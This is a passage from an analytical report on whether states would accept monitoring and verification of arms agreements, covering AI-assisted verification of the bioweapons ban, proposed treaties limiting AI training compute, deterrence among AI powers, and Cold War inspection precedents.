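Iran took a similar position on the day of the American event. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Ali Bahreini*, Bahreini (2025), its ambassador, called a legally binding instrument indispensable and blamed the United States for obstructing one in 2001. He said that voluntary measures could not replace it, and he did not mention AI. He argued that binding rules would reduce "unfounded accusations" by giving members an impartial way to settle them. Mahley had rejected the protocol partly because he expected it to encourage such accusations. Both views are reasonable, and whether a binding instrument would reduce or encourage unfounded accusations depends largely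 on who judges the evidence.

Much of Bahreini's speech was about sanctions, which he said denied Iran the peaceful technology that the convention promises. He also accused Israel of attacking declared biological and public health facilities in Iran that June. If Iran believes this, it has the same reason to distrust a database of biological laboratories as it has to distrust nuclear inspectors, since an enemy could use information from either to choose targets. Iran has not made this argument about AI, so this is an inference.

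Zanders writes that Trump's announcement drew no response apart from a few commentaries. This silence is poor evidence of opposition, because the United States had submitted no paper to the Working Group explaining its idea and other governments had nothing specific to accept or refuse.

Fluegel thought they should respond anyway. He did not expect AI to solve the difficulties of verification, but he saw the speech as a rare sign of interest from a president who distrusts international institutions. He suggested that the United States could supply poorer members with AI tools for medical research and their yearly reports. This would help the United States meet its duty to cooperate in peaceful biology and would promote American technology. The suggestion is politically shrewd, although it would leave those countries dependent on a foreign supplier.

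### The Geneva talks in 2026

The BWC Working Group's task was to agree on a report for the treaty's next review conference, in 2027. It had hoped to finish in 2025 but had to schedule three more sessions for 2026. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) encourages members to watch "emerging and converging technologies" for risks and opportunities, but its recommendations on science and technology do not mention AI by name.

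When the August 2026 session opened, the chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, mentioned reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses unlike any seen in nature. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he said that AI and biology were together creating security challenges as well as opportunities for medicine. He was not talking about using AI to verify the ban. Guthrie's reports on the February and August sessions describe no debate about Trump's proposal. They don't reproduce all of the latest draft, dated 27 August, so it may still mention AI. The only working paper submitted by the start of the August session was Iran's, on prohibiting attacks on medical and biological facilities.

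Members argued about what verification should cover. In February, the United States proposed that a future group on verification concentrate on Article I, which contains the ban, and Article II, which requires members to destroy existing weapons or convert them to peaceful use. Many delegations objected, according to CBW Events. Some wanted to include Article X, which promises the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Verification would then also cover whether rich countries were withholding technology, as Iran says they are. Others pointed out that the convention contains prohibitions outside Articles I and II.

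The Dutch diplomat responsible for this part of the text found a compromise in August. The new wording follows the structure of Article I, covering prohibited activities, then germs and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. The diplomat told delegates that it avoided prescribing too closely what experts should discuss, according to another automatic UN transcript. The meeting accepted the wording, which seems closer to what the United States wanted than to a review of every article, but is loose enough for others to raise their concerns later.

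A second dispute was about the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which members had chosen in 2022 to avoid prejudging whether the measures would be binding. In February, some delegations said that no effective verification system could be voluntary. Others preferred a binding core with voluntary additions. CBW Events reported that the United States questioned the phrase again in August, and that three days later the facilitator still listed it among the unresolved difficulties. Guthrie doesn't record exactly what the Americans objected to. In 2001, Mahley had stressed that a binding agreement would need the consent of the US Senate. A voluntary AI system might not need that consent, but the governments that other countries most suspected could stay out of it.

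India proposed in August that any verification arrangement should apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties". The proposal was not specifically about AI, but AI would make equal treatment harder. Software that searches scientific papers, patents and company records will find much more about an open country than a closed one, so it might lead to more questions about Denmark than about North Korea. Mahley made a similar complaint in 2001, when he predicted that most visits would go to the countries least likely to be making weapons.

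According to CBW Events, Russia and Iran were the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. A week before the August session, Russian and Iranian ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in several international bodies, including this one. Russia wanted members to consider its proposal for reports on military laboratories abroad. Iran would not agree to the paragraphs on peaceful cooperation. In December 2025, Guthrie had written that Russia's constant interventions could reflect concern for the quality of the text or be a way to use up time without openly blocking an agreement, and that it was hard to tell which from inside the room.

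The United States also held up parts of the text. It opposed references to equal representation of regions and sexes among scientific advisers, resisted letting donors other than member states pay into a cooperation fund, and proposed deleting a mention of the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that it had supported in 2022. These disputes have little to do with AI, but they matter for AI verification because members can adopt the report only if everyone accepts all of it.

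By the end of August, members had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text. The text includes a plan for the 2027 review conference to set up another working group, open to all members, on compliance and verification. The last negotiating session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" if it fails.

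Even if negotiations succeeded, an AI verification system would be a long way off. CBW Events reported that when Russia raised the prospect of a permanent organisation for the convention in December 2025, other delegates replied that creating one would take a decade or more, even if negotiations began at once. An AI system designed today would be long out of date by then, so an agreement would have to include a way of approving new software.

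### Secret data and unexplained results

After Trump's speech, Guthrie raised two questions much more specific to AI. The first was whether a system shared by members might be trained on classified information, which could then leak. The second was whether governments would trust an AI system's results, since people usually can't see how it produced them.

The best examples of hidden weapons programmes are probably in intelligence files, but a model trained on those files might reproduce parts of them when someone asked the right question. Even if it never did, a cheating government could give it descriptions of its own secret laboratories and learn how to avoid being flagged. Training the model only on public information would make it safer to share, but would give it less information about how governments hide weapons.

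Biodefence creates a similar problem. To distinguish defensive research from weapons research, the model would need examples of defensive research. The United States refused to declare much of this work in 2001, and to share it for training, it would have to trust that nobody could recover the details from the shared model. Each country could instead train its own system on its own secrets. That might produce a better intelligence tool, but other countries would have no more reason to believe accusations based on it than those of an intelligence agency.

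Guthrie's question about trust resembles Iran's complaint about the nuclear inspectors' software, but it is harder to answer for biology. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. When a model flags a vaccine factory, the result rests partly on a guess about the owners' intentions, and the factory may contain nothing that shows whether the guess is right. A modern AI system can write an explanation of its result, but the explanation may not describe how the system reached the result. A result that clears a factory is also hard to trust, because other countries won't know what kinds of weapons work the model tends to miss.

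Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, argues that AI can support declarations, consultations and on-site assessments but cannot replace them. She makes the case in *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025), written for the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Used this way, the software would help people decide where to ask questions, and they would then look for evidence that others could check. A government could reject the software's reasoning and still accept the evidence. Lentzos also urges states to decide what verification should achieve before choosing the tools, whereas the American proposal started with the tools.

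Lentzos is more optimistic about secrecy, saying that AI, properly applied, could find patterns and anomalies without compromising legitimate research or commercial confidentiality. But Mahley's worry about what an inspector might infer applies even more to software, which can combine individually harmless details to infer secrets, as in the earlier example of the ammunition plant.

AI would change each of the main American objections from 2001, though not always for the better. The entries below are inferences because, in Zanders's account of the December event, no American official explained how AI would overcome those objections.

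| Objection in 2001 | How AI might help | How AI might make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| There are too many facilities to declare or visit | Software can search records on tens of thousands of sites | A long list of suspects may contain few real violators |
| Inspections could expose biodefence work | Better use of public data might reduce the need for visits | A shared model might need secret examples for training |
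| Inspections could expose commercial secrets | Software could report only what inspectors need | Software could infer secrets from harmless details |
| Rivals could make false accusations | An agreed system might be fairer than a rival's claims | An accusation might look objective even if nobody could explain it |

AI would probably help most with the number of facilities to monitor, which was central to Mahley's case. But when violations are rare, most alarms are false, as the earlier example of 10,000 laboratories showed. Someone has to investigate each alarm, and the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto.

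## Would states accept a worldwide system that can stop dangerous technology?

The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the job of acting on a warning. Several writers have proposed systems that would detect dangerous activity anywhere in the world and stop it. A government could raise all four objections to such a system.

### Monitoring everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for such a system in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed in their effects), but a future one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials. Deterrence would fail because a few people don't care about punishment. If only one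 person in ten million would use such a bomb, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 attackers.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop individuals in advance, no one can reliably stop states from harming the common interest, and people's motives vary so much that some would choose destruction. Much better preventive policing would deal with dangerous individuals, and much stronger global governance would deal with dangerous states.

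To illustrate the policing, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station looks at the recording and can ask for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output. He doesn't show that anyone could build it for that price, and his estimate leaves out the cost of overcoming a government that refused. False alarms would also be a problem. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would look through the cameras of about 8,000 innocent people.

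Bostrom doesn't claim the hypothesis is true. He says the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and he warns that despots could use the same systems to stay in power.

In his 2012 article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed putting an AI in charge. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves too fast for people to predict or control it. The nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly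 increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose.

The last safeguard protects humanity as a whole but not individual states. A country of 50 million has less than 1 per cent of the world's people, so the nanny could act against the wishes of everyone in that country.

If generals and ministers wore Bostrom's tags, the system's operators would hear cabinet meetings and see inside missile bases. But if they were exempt, the system would not monitor the people best able to build weapons of mass destruction. A government could accept an exemption for its own officials but would hardly want its rivals to have one.

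### Why a rival might attack first

Whoever ran such a system would decide which technologies were dangerous. The operator could shut down a terrorist's laboratory, but it could also shut down a rival's new submarine programme, and the rival would have no comparable way to retaliate. Other states would find it hard to believe a promise to use the system only against terrorists, for the same reason that a state can't credibly promise not to exploit what its inspectors learn. The promise would also have to bind every later government.

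Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of dominance a "strategic monopoly" and argue that rivals would act before anyone achieved it. They note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these examples are stronger evidence that people consider preventive attacks than that governments carry them out.

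The period before completion is the most dangerous because an attack is more likely to succeed then. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival sees a 20 per cent chance that the finished system would be used to subdue it, which it counts as a loss of 100. If an attack now has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, it avoids an average loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, and makes sense if the rival expects to lose less than 10 by attacking. Once the system works, the chance of stopping it may fall to 5 per cent, which would reduce the benefit of attacking to 1. The rival therefore has a reason to attack early, even though it thinks the system would probably never be used against it.

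International ownership could lower the 20 per cent, but governments would still argue over who appointed the director and where the computers were located. The United States and the Soviet Union had much the same argument about atomic energy in 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the technology under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to a new UN commission. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Punishment for violations would be certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the control system was working.

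The plan grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which American officials and scientists had written a few months earlier. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) recounts that the report's writers unanimously believed a system based on inspection and policing offered no prospect of security. Their reasons were "not merely technical", and they thought earlier proposals had paid too little attention to national rivalries. If countries ran their own plants, inspectors would have to work out what each one was for, whereas if only an international authority could run them, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Baruch added the clauses on punishment and the veto.

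Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months after it took effect. Detailed controls would come later, and the veto would remain. In December, the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks then stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

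Each side had asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The Soviets also expected the United States and friendly countries to have a majority in the Authority. In 1947, Gromyko raised an early form of the interference objection when he complained that such extensive control would interfere in countries' economic life.

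But better terms might not have saved the plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented it, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he probably wanted one whatever the Americans offered.

### The case for a monopoly on advanced AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the idea behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report is worth reconsidering. In their version, a single international organisation would control the most advanced AI and deter others from developing it. The organisation could, for example, be a laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics centre. They argue for this approach largely by pointing to weaknesses in the alternatives.

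One alternative is a club of leading AI states that deny the technology to others and agree on norms for using it, much as the nuclear powers do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Powerful states like this arrangement because it preserves their lead. It is also easier to enforce, since tracking goods between countries is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside them, and the tenth state to get a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. But a club does little to restrain its own members. If the main danger is losing control of an AI system during development, a race between the United States and China would still be dangerous.

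States could instead agree to limit AI development and verify the limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers doing this for a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The nuclear powers gave up biological weapons, but British analysts had concluded that these would add "negligible" deterrence beyond the hydrogen bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit when few strategists thought they would be useful. In 1972 the United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences, but it withdrew once the technology began to look workable.

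The superpowers let inspectors watch missile plants under the INF Treaty, but both kept plenty of other nuclear weapons, so the treaty is not a counterexample to the historical claim. That claim is sound but narrow, because almost every arms treaty has left its members some substitute for what they gave up. There is therefore very little historical evidence either way about a technology that has no substitute.

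AI also has military uses that verification could ruin. Inspectors can count artillery shells without making them less effective, but a cyber weapon works mainly because the enemy doesn't know about it. A state that listed its cyber weapons for inspectors would therefore lose much of their value.

A monopoly could make monitoring less invasive. If only one organisation may train advanced AI, monitors mainly have to check that nobody else is doing it, rather than judge whether dozens of permitted national projects are each staying within a limit. But states would give up some sovereignty, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states fear their rivals will capture such an institution. They conclude that it is too soon to say whether a club, verified limits or a monopoly is most feasible.

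A monopoly would also be harder to protect for AI than for uranium. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed spreading the Authority's plants among countries, so that a government seizing the plants on its soil would not gain a large lead over the others. But a thief could copy a trained AI model without seizing the building, and everyone else might not learn of the theft until the copy was in use.

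### What limits on AI would open to inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for verified limits, in the form of a draft treaty. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, or AI much better than people at all mental tasks, until they can do so safely, which may take decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is slightly fewer than developers used for many leading models in 2025. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.

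Within 120 days, states would have to declare every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep them all in monitored facilities. The table shows the main requirements, and its right-hand column is inferred from the objections described earlier.

| What the draft requires | What a government might fear |
|---|---|
| A register of chips, with locations and any serial numbers, updated at least every 90 days | An enemy would know which sites to hack or bomb |
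| Continuous checks at declared sites, which could include inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work | Foreigners could learn about companies' methods or secret government work |
| Access to suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year | Inspectors could see unrelated military secrets |
| Checks on researchers, such as interviews, employment records and auditors inside some organisations | Rivals could identify and recruit its best scientists |
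| Possibly, devices that let the treaty's governing council switch chips off | Its economy would depend on outsiders' permission |

The first fear is easy to understand, because Scher and colleagues say that one advantage of putting chips in fewer places is that other states can more easily watch them and, if necessary, disable them.

The checks have to be continuous because large data centres are fast. By the draft's estimates, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 would take less than three hours, so monthly inspections could easily miss a banned run. A real run on that many chips would probably be less efficient, but still much too fast for occasional visits.

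Research is harder to control. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a project that once needed 16 H100s would need less than one, and monitors would have to look for dangerous work on a single chip. The draft therefore bans some AI research too. It envisages interviews with scientists and protects whistleblowers, whom other countries would have to offer asylum. A government could easily see the offer of asylum as encouraging its citizens to defect.

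The draft makes some concessions to national security. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Owners could keep their data centres, and an inspected country could reject individual inspectors. But each exception gives other countries a reason to suspect that a secret project is hidden where inspectors can't go. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for different sites might seem unfair.

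As a concession to the two strongest AI powers, the draft gives a veto each to the United States and China, the first members of its Executive Council. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto. A surprise inspection needs the consent of both countries, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, while together they could order one in France or India. The treaty's technical body would also have to pass all its information to the two governments unfiltered. Iran accuses nuclear inspectors of indirectly informing its enemies, but under this treaty a government would know from the start that its data was going to Washington and Beijing. These terms might make the agreement easier for the United States and China to accept, but harder for almost every other state.

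As a last resort, a treaty member could sabotage, seize or bomb another country's AI hardware, even if that country had never joined. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues justify such attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. A government that doubts the danger would see the treaty as authorising others to attack it.

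*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025), an opinion article published ten months earlier, argues against any binding limits on American AI. McBride and Thierer say monitors would need deep access to models, data and code, which rivals are very unlikely to grant. They also expect countries to break such agreements when their security is at stake, so the United States would give up its lead and get nothing in return. Chip monitoring partly answers the first argument, because chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. But the draft would also let inspectors see the training data for approved medium-sized runs, with safeguards against leaks.

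Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up America's technological lead and might expose sensitive information. They also say the political will for it doesn't yet exist. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the risk of extinction, but this hope isn't evidence of how governments behave.

### The right to leave

A government might accept strict limits more readily if it could get out of them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers when a limit on computing power should end and ranks what governments would want from the conditions for relaxing it. Accuracy comes first, so that the limit rises only when the danger has actually fallen. Preserving sovereignty comes second, ahead of whether a condition can be verified and whether it has a precedent in earlier treaties.

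This ranking is a judgement made without asking governments. Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and he expects those that fear it more to care less about sovereignty. The Trump administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, dismisses existential risk, so the administration would probably put sovereignty first if it negotiated at all.

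His assessments show how hard it is to satisfy the top two criteria together. He rates a right to withdraw after extraordinary events high on sovereignty but low on accuracy, since a state could leave while AI was still dangerous. He rates waiting for a global AI development project low on sovereignty because the project might become powerful compared with any single country, which is a problem for the international monopoly. A panel of experts could decide when AI was safe, but governments might disagree with its verdict and resent being bound by it.

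Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, which the members would need to approve. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that was the shortest time anyone had taken to build a leading-edge data centre, so members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. This notice period would not be unusual, since New START required three months and its predecessor START required six.

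A short notice period for withdrawal keeps a government from being trapped in the agreement but makes the agreement less valuable to everyone else. A member could prepare for a huge training run, wait out the four-month notice period and start, using data centres that the agreement had let it keep. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically build advanced AI.

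### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can restrain each other without an agreement. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would begin with espionage. They might then secretly corrupt that country's training data, openly attack its power supply with computer viruses and, if all else failed, bomb its data centres. In theory, no country would try, because each would expect this response. Burying data centres would offer little protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

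This theory still requires some cooperation between states, although it does not depend on their consent. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to understand in advance which acts would bring which response, to agree not to fortify their data centres, and to build them away from cities. They also suggest that states could use the threat of attack to demand inspections, which would help them avoid bombing data centres that only run chatbots. A government that objects to inspectors would have to compare them with saboteurs, who intrude much further and follow no agreed rules.

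The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. A nuclear attack and the retaliation for it are both unmistakable, but AI training runs often go wrong on their own. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it provides cover for sabotage. However, if sabotage looks like a software bug, the targeted government won't know it is being warned to stop. It might also mistake a real bug for sabotage and retaliate.

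The best precedents also involve a much weaker target. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the June 2025 air strikes on Iran. Unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Such attacks can delay a programme while making it harder for outsiders to see what remains. Iran rebuilt after Stuxnet, and after the strikes it shut inspectors out of the bombed sites.

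### What Washington and Beijing have done

The United States has clearly opposed worldwide control. In September 2025, Kratsios told a UN Security Council debate that it rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. A day earlier, Trump had proposed an AI system for verifying the biological weapons ban, so the United States seems to object to control by others rather than to monitoring. But Kratsios was mainly opposing international regulation of AI, and he was not responding to a scheme like Bostrom's.

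China supports a larger role for the UN. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report by experts from Chinese universities and companies and some foreign colleagues, also argues for a UN-centred system. It blames export controls and "technological blockades" for making countries less willing to cooperate. The report isn't government policy, and supporting UN coordination doesn't mean China would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

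Efforts to track AI chips provide better evidence of how the two governments might react to monitoring. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives. Under the bills as introduced, advanced AI chips could not be exported without a way to verify their location, and exporters would have to report chips that had been diverted. The aim was to stop smuggling to countries such as China. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

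One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away:

(200 × 10) ÷ 2 = 1,000

A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive faster than the signal travels. The method doesn't require access to the chip's data or the power to switch the chip off. But a foreign buyer would have to trust that the manufacturer had added nothing else.

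On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for chip tracking, and claims by American AI experts that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, and the regulator published no proof that they did.

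China also had a commercial reason to make foreign chips look risky, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese ones. The episode is still the closest real test of the hardware controls in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the Chinese government objected to the mere possibility of a remote switch. But Washington might have controlled that switch alone, while under the draft China would share control. Finke mentions proposals that go further, in which each signatory holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding it. China could then switch off American data centres too, which Congress might find as hard to accept as Beijing finds a backdoor in the H20.

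Despite these disputes, talks between the two governments have since advanced. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two sides were due to talk again by November. Such a channel lets each government decide what to tell the other, so neither has to open its data centres to inspection to take part.

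## Do these objections decide whether agreements are reached?

A government that refuses inspections will usually say that it is protecting its security or sovereignty. That may be true, but the government may also be planning to cheat, trying to keep a military lead, protecting its companies, worrying about its own legislature or holding out for a better offer, and few governments would admit to any of these.

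The explanations predict different behaviour, so it is possible to test them, at least roughly.

| Explanation | What the state should do if the explanation is right |
|---|---|
| Fear of exposure | Accept limits that others can check from outside, refuse intrusive access, and relent if it can shield its secrets |
| Fear of outside authority | Resist even rules without inspections if outsiders would write or interpret them |
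| Intent to cheat | Welcome a ban that nobody checks, and keep inspectors away from the violations however well it could shield other secrets |
| Military advantage | Resist the limit itself, with or without monitoring |
| Commercial interest | Resist where its companies have most to lose, and relent if the terms protect them |
| Domestic politics | Change position when its government or legislature changes, although its secrets are the same |
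| Bargaining | Drop the objection in return for something unrelated |

A government's stated reason for refusing inspections is weak evidence of its honesty, because honest and cheating states will often give the same reason. Suppose an honest government with secrets to protect would cite secrecy 90 per cent of the time, and a cheating one 80 per cent. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should, after hearing this objection, put the chance that the government is honest at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. How a government responds to an offer can be more informative. If an honest government would accept inspections that shielded its secrets 60 per cent of the time, and a cheating one only 10 per cent, acceptance would raise the estimate from 50 to about 86 per cent. The most useful cases are therefore those in which the terms of access changed and the state had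 to respond.

### Open Skies, refused and then accepted

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, dismissed the idea as espionage.

Fear of exposure explains the Soviet refusal well. The Soviet Union had fewer long-range bombers than American intelligence feared, and photographs would have revealed this. It also had less to gain from the exchange, since foreigners could already learn far more about American bases than about Soviet ones from maps and newspapers. But Eisenhower later said he had been sure the Soviets would refuse. An offer made in that expectation is partly propaganda, so the refusal is weak evidence of what Moscow would have accepted on better terms.

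President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992. The treaty limited cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry, and let every member obtain the pictures. The host could inspect the aircraft beforehand, put its own officers on board or insist on supplying the plane. In return, it could restrict flights only for safety reasons.

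Those safeguards are consistent with the exposure explanation, but a lot else had changed since 1955. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so aircraft had less left to reveal. The Soviet Union had also collapsed by the time of the signing, and the new Russian government wanted good relations with the West.

The treaty's decline is harder to attribute to exposure. When the United States left in 2020, it complained of Russian spying, but also that Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. Russia left in December 2021 because, it said, it could get no guarantee that America's allies would stop passing pictures of Russia to Washington, while Russian planes could no longer fly over the United States. Its complaint was therefore mostly about reciprocity. More than 30 countries stayed in, including Germany, which Russian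 aircraft had also photographed. President Biden had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate but decided in 2021 not to rejoin, so party alone doesn't explain the American position.

### Three inspections or seven?

In October 1958, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments outside a country could detect most explosions in the air, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. The Western governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

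In 1960 the Americans wanted about 20 visits a year and the Soviets offered three. The Soviets later withdrew their offer, then proposed two or three in December 1962. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

The number of inspections affected the chance of catching a cheat, so the dispute over it was not merely symbolic. Suppose, with invented figures, that instruments record 50 unexplained tremors a year and that five of them are secret tests. Suppose also that inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test when they visit one.

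| Visits a year | Chance of catching at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| 3 | 28% |
| 7 | 55% |
| 20 | 93% |

The number of inspections mattered much less for Soviet secrecy. A government that can tolerate three foreign teams near its earthquake zones can probably tolerate seven, especially if it controls their route. Domestic politics seems to explain the gap between three and seven better. Khrushchev told a visiting American editor, Norman Cousins, that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections because he believed this would satisfy Washington, and that the demand for more had made him look foolish. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators thought even seven inspections were too few.

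Yet Khrushchev also wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, and that this might have encouraged an attack. This is better evidence that he feared exposure than his public complaints about spying, because he had lost power by the time he wrote it and gained little by admitting weakness.

In July 1963 the negotiators set aside the problem of underground tests. In less than two weeks they agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations without entering the other's territory. This is the clearest comparison among the historical cases because the same governments, in the same summer, accepted only the part of a ban that needed no inspectors.

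Military advantage could also explain this result. American military chiefs supported the treaty only on condition that a vigorous programme of underground tests continued, and the United States carried out far more tests after 1963 than before. Perhaps both sides dropped underground tests from the ban because they wanted to continue them, and the dispute over inspections gave them a respectable reason. The dispute and the wish to keep testing probably reinforced each other.

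Later events also suggest that inspections were only part of the obstacle. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers underground tests and provides for on-site inspections. Australia told the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, that 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Britain alone hosts 13 of the treaty's monitoring facilities. But the treaty can't take effect until certain countries ratify it, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty (Bjertén and Varella, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, 2025). It explained that it was not pursuing ratification and that parts of the text conflicted with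 its policy or were under review (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

### Why the INF Treaty could have inspectors

The INF Treaty of 1987 went much further than anything Khrushchev had considered. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and this limit fell in stages to ten. The host had to bring inspectors to the chosen site within nine hours. Each side also kept a resident team outside one of the other's missile factories, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah.

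These rights had firm limits. Inspectors could visit only the places listed under the treaty, so finding a secret missile anywhere else was left to satellites and spies. Inspectors also didn't need to count how many missiles remained, because the treaty abolished the whole class and even one would be a violation.

Narrower access clearly made the treaty on intermediate-range missiles easier to accept, as the retreat from "anytime, anywhere" inspections showed, but the dispute that had delayed it was over missile defence. Reagan and Gorbachev came close to much larger nuclear cuts at Reykjavik in October 1986. The summit failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining Reagan's missile-defence programme to the laboratory. In February 1987 he stopped making an agreement on intermediate-range missiles depend on that issue, and the treaty followed within the year. The delay may have reflected bargaining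 or a real fear of missile defence, neither of which had to do with letting inspectors in.

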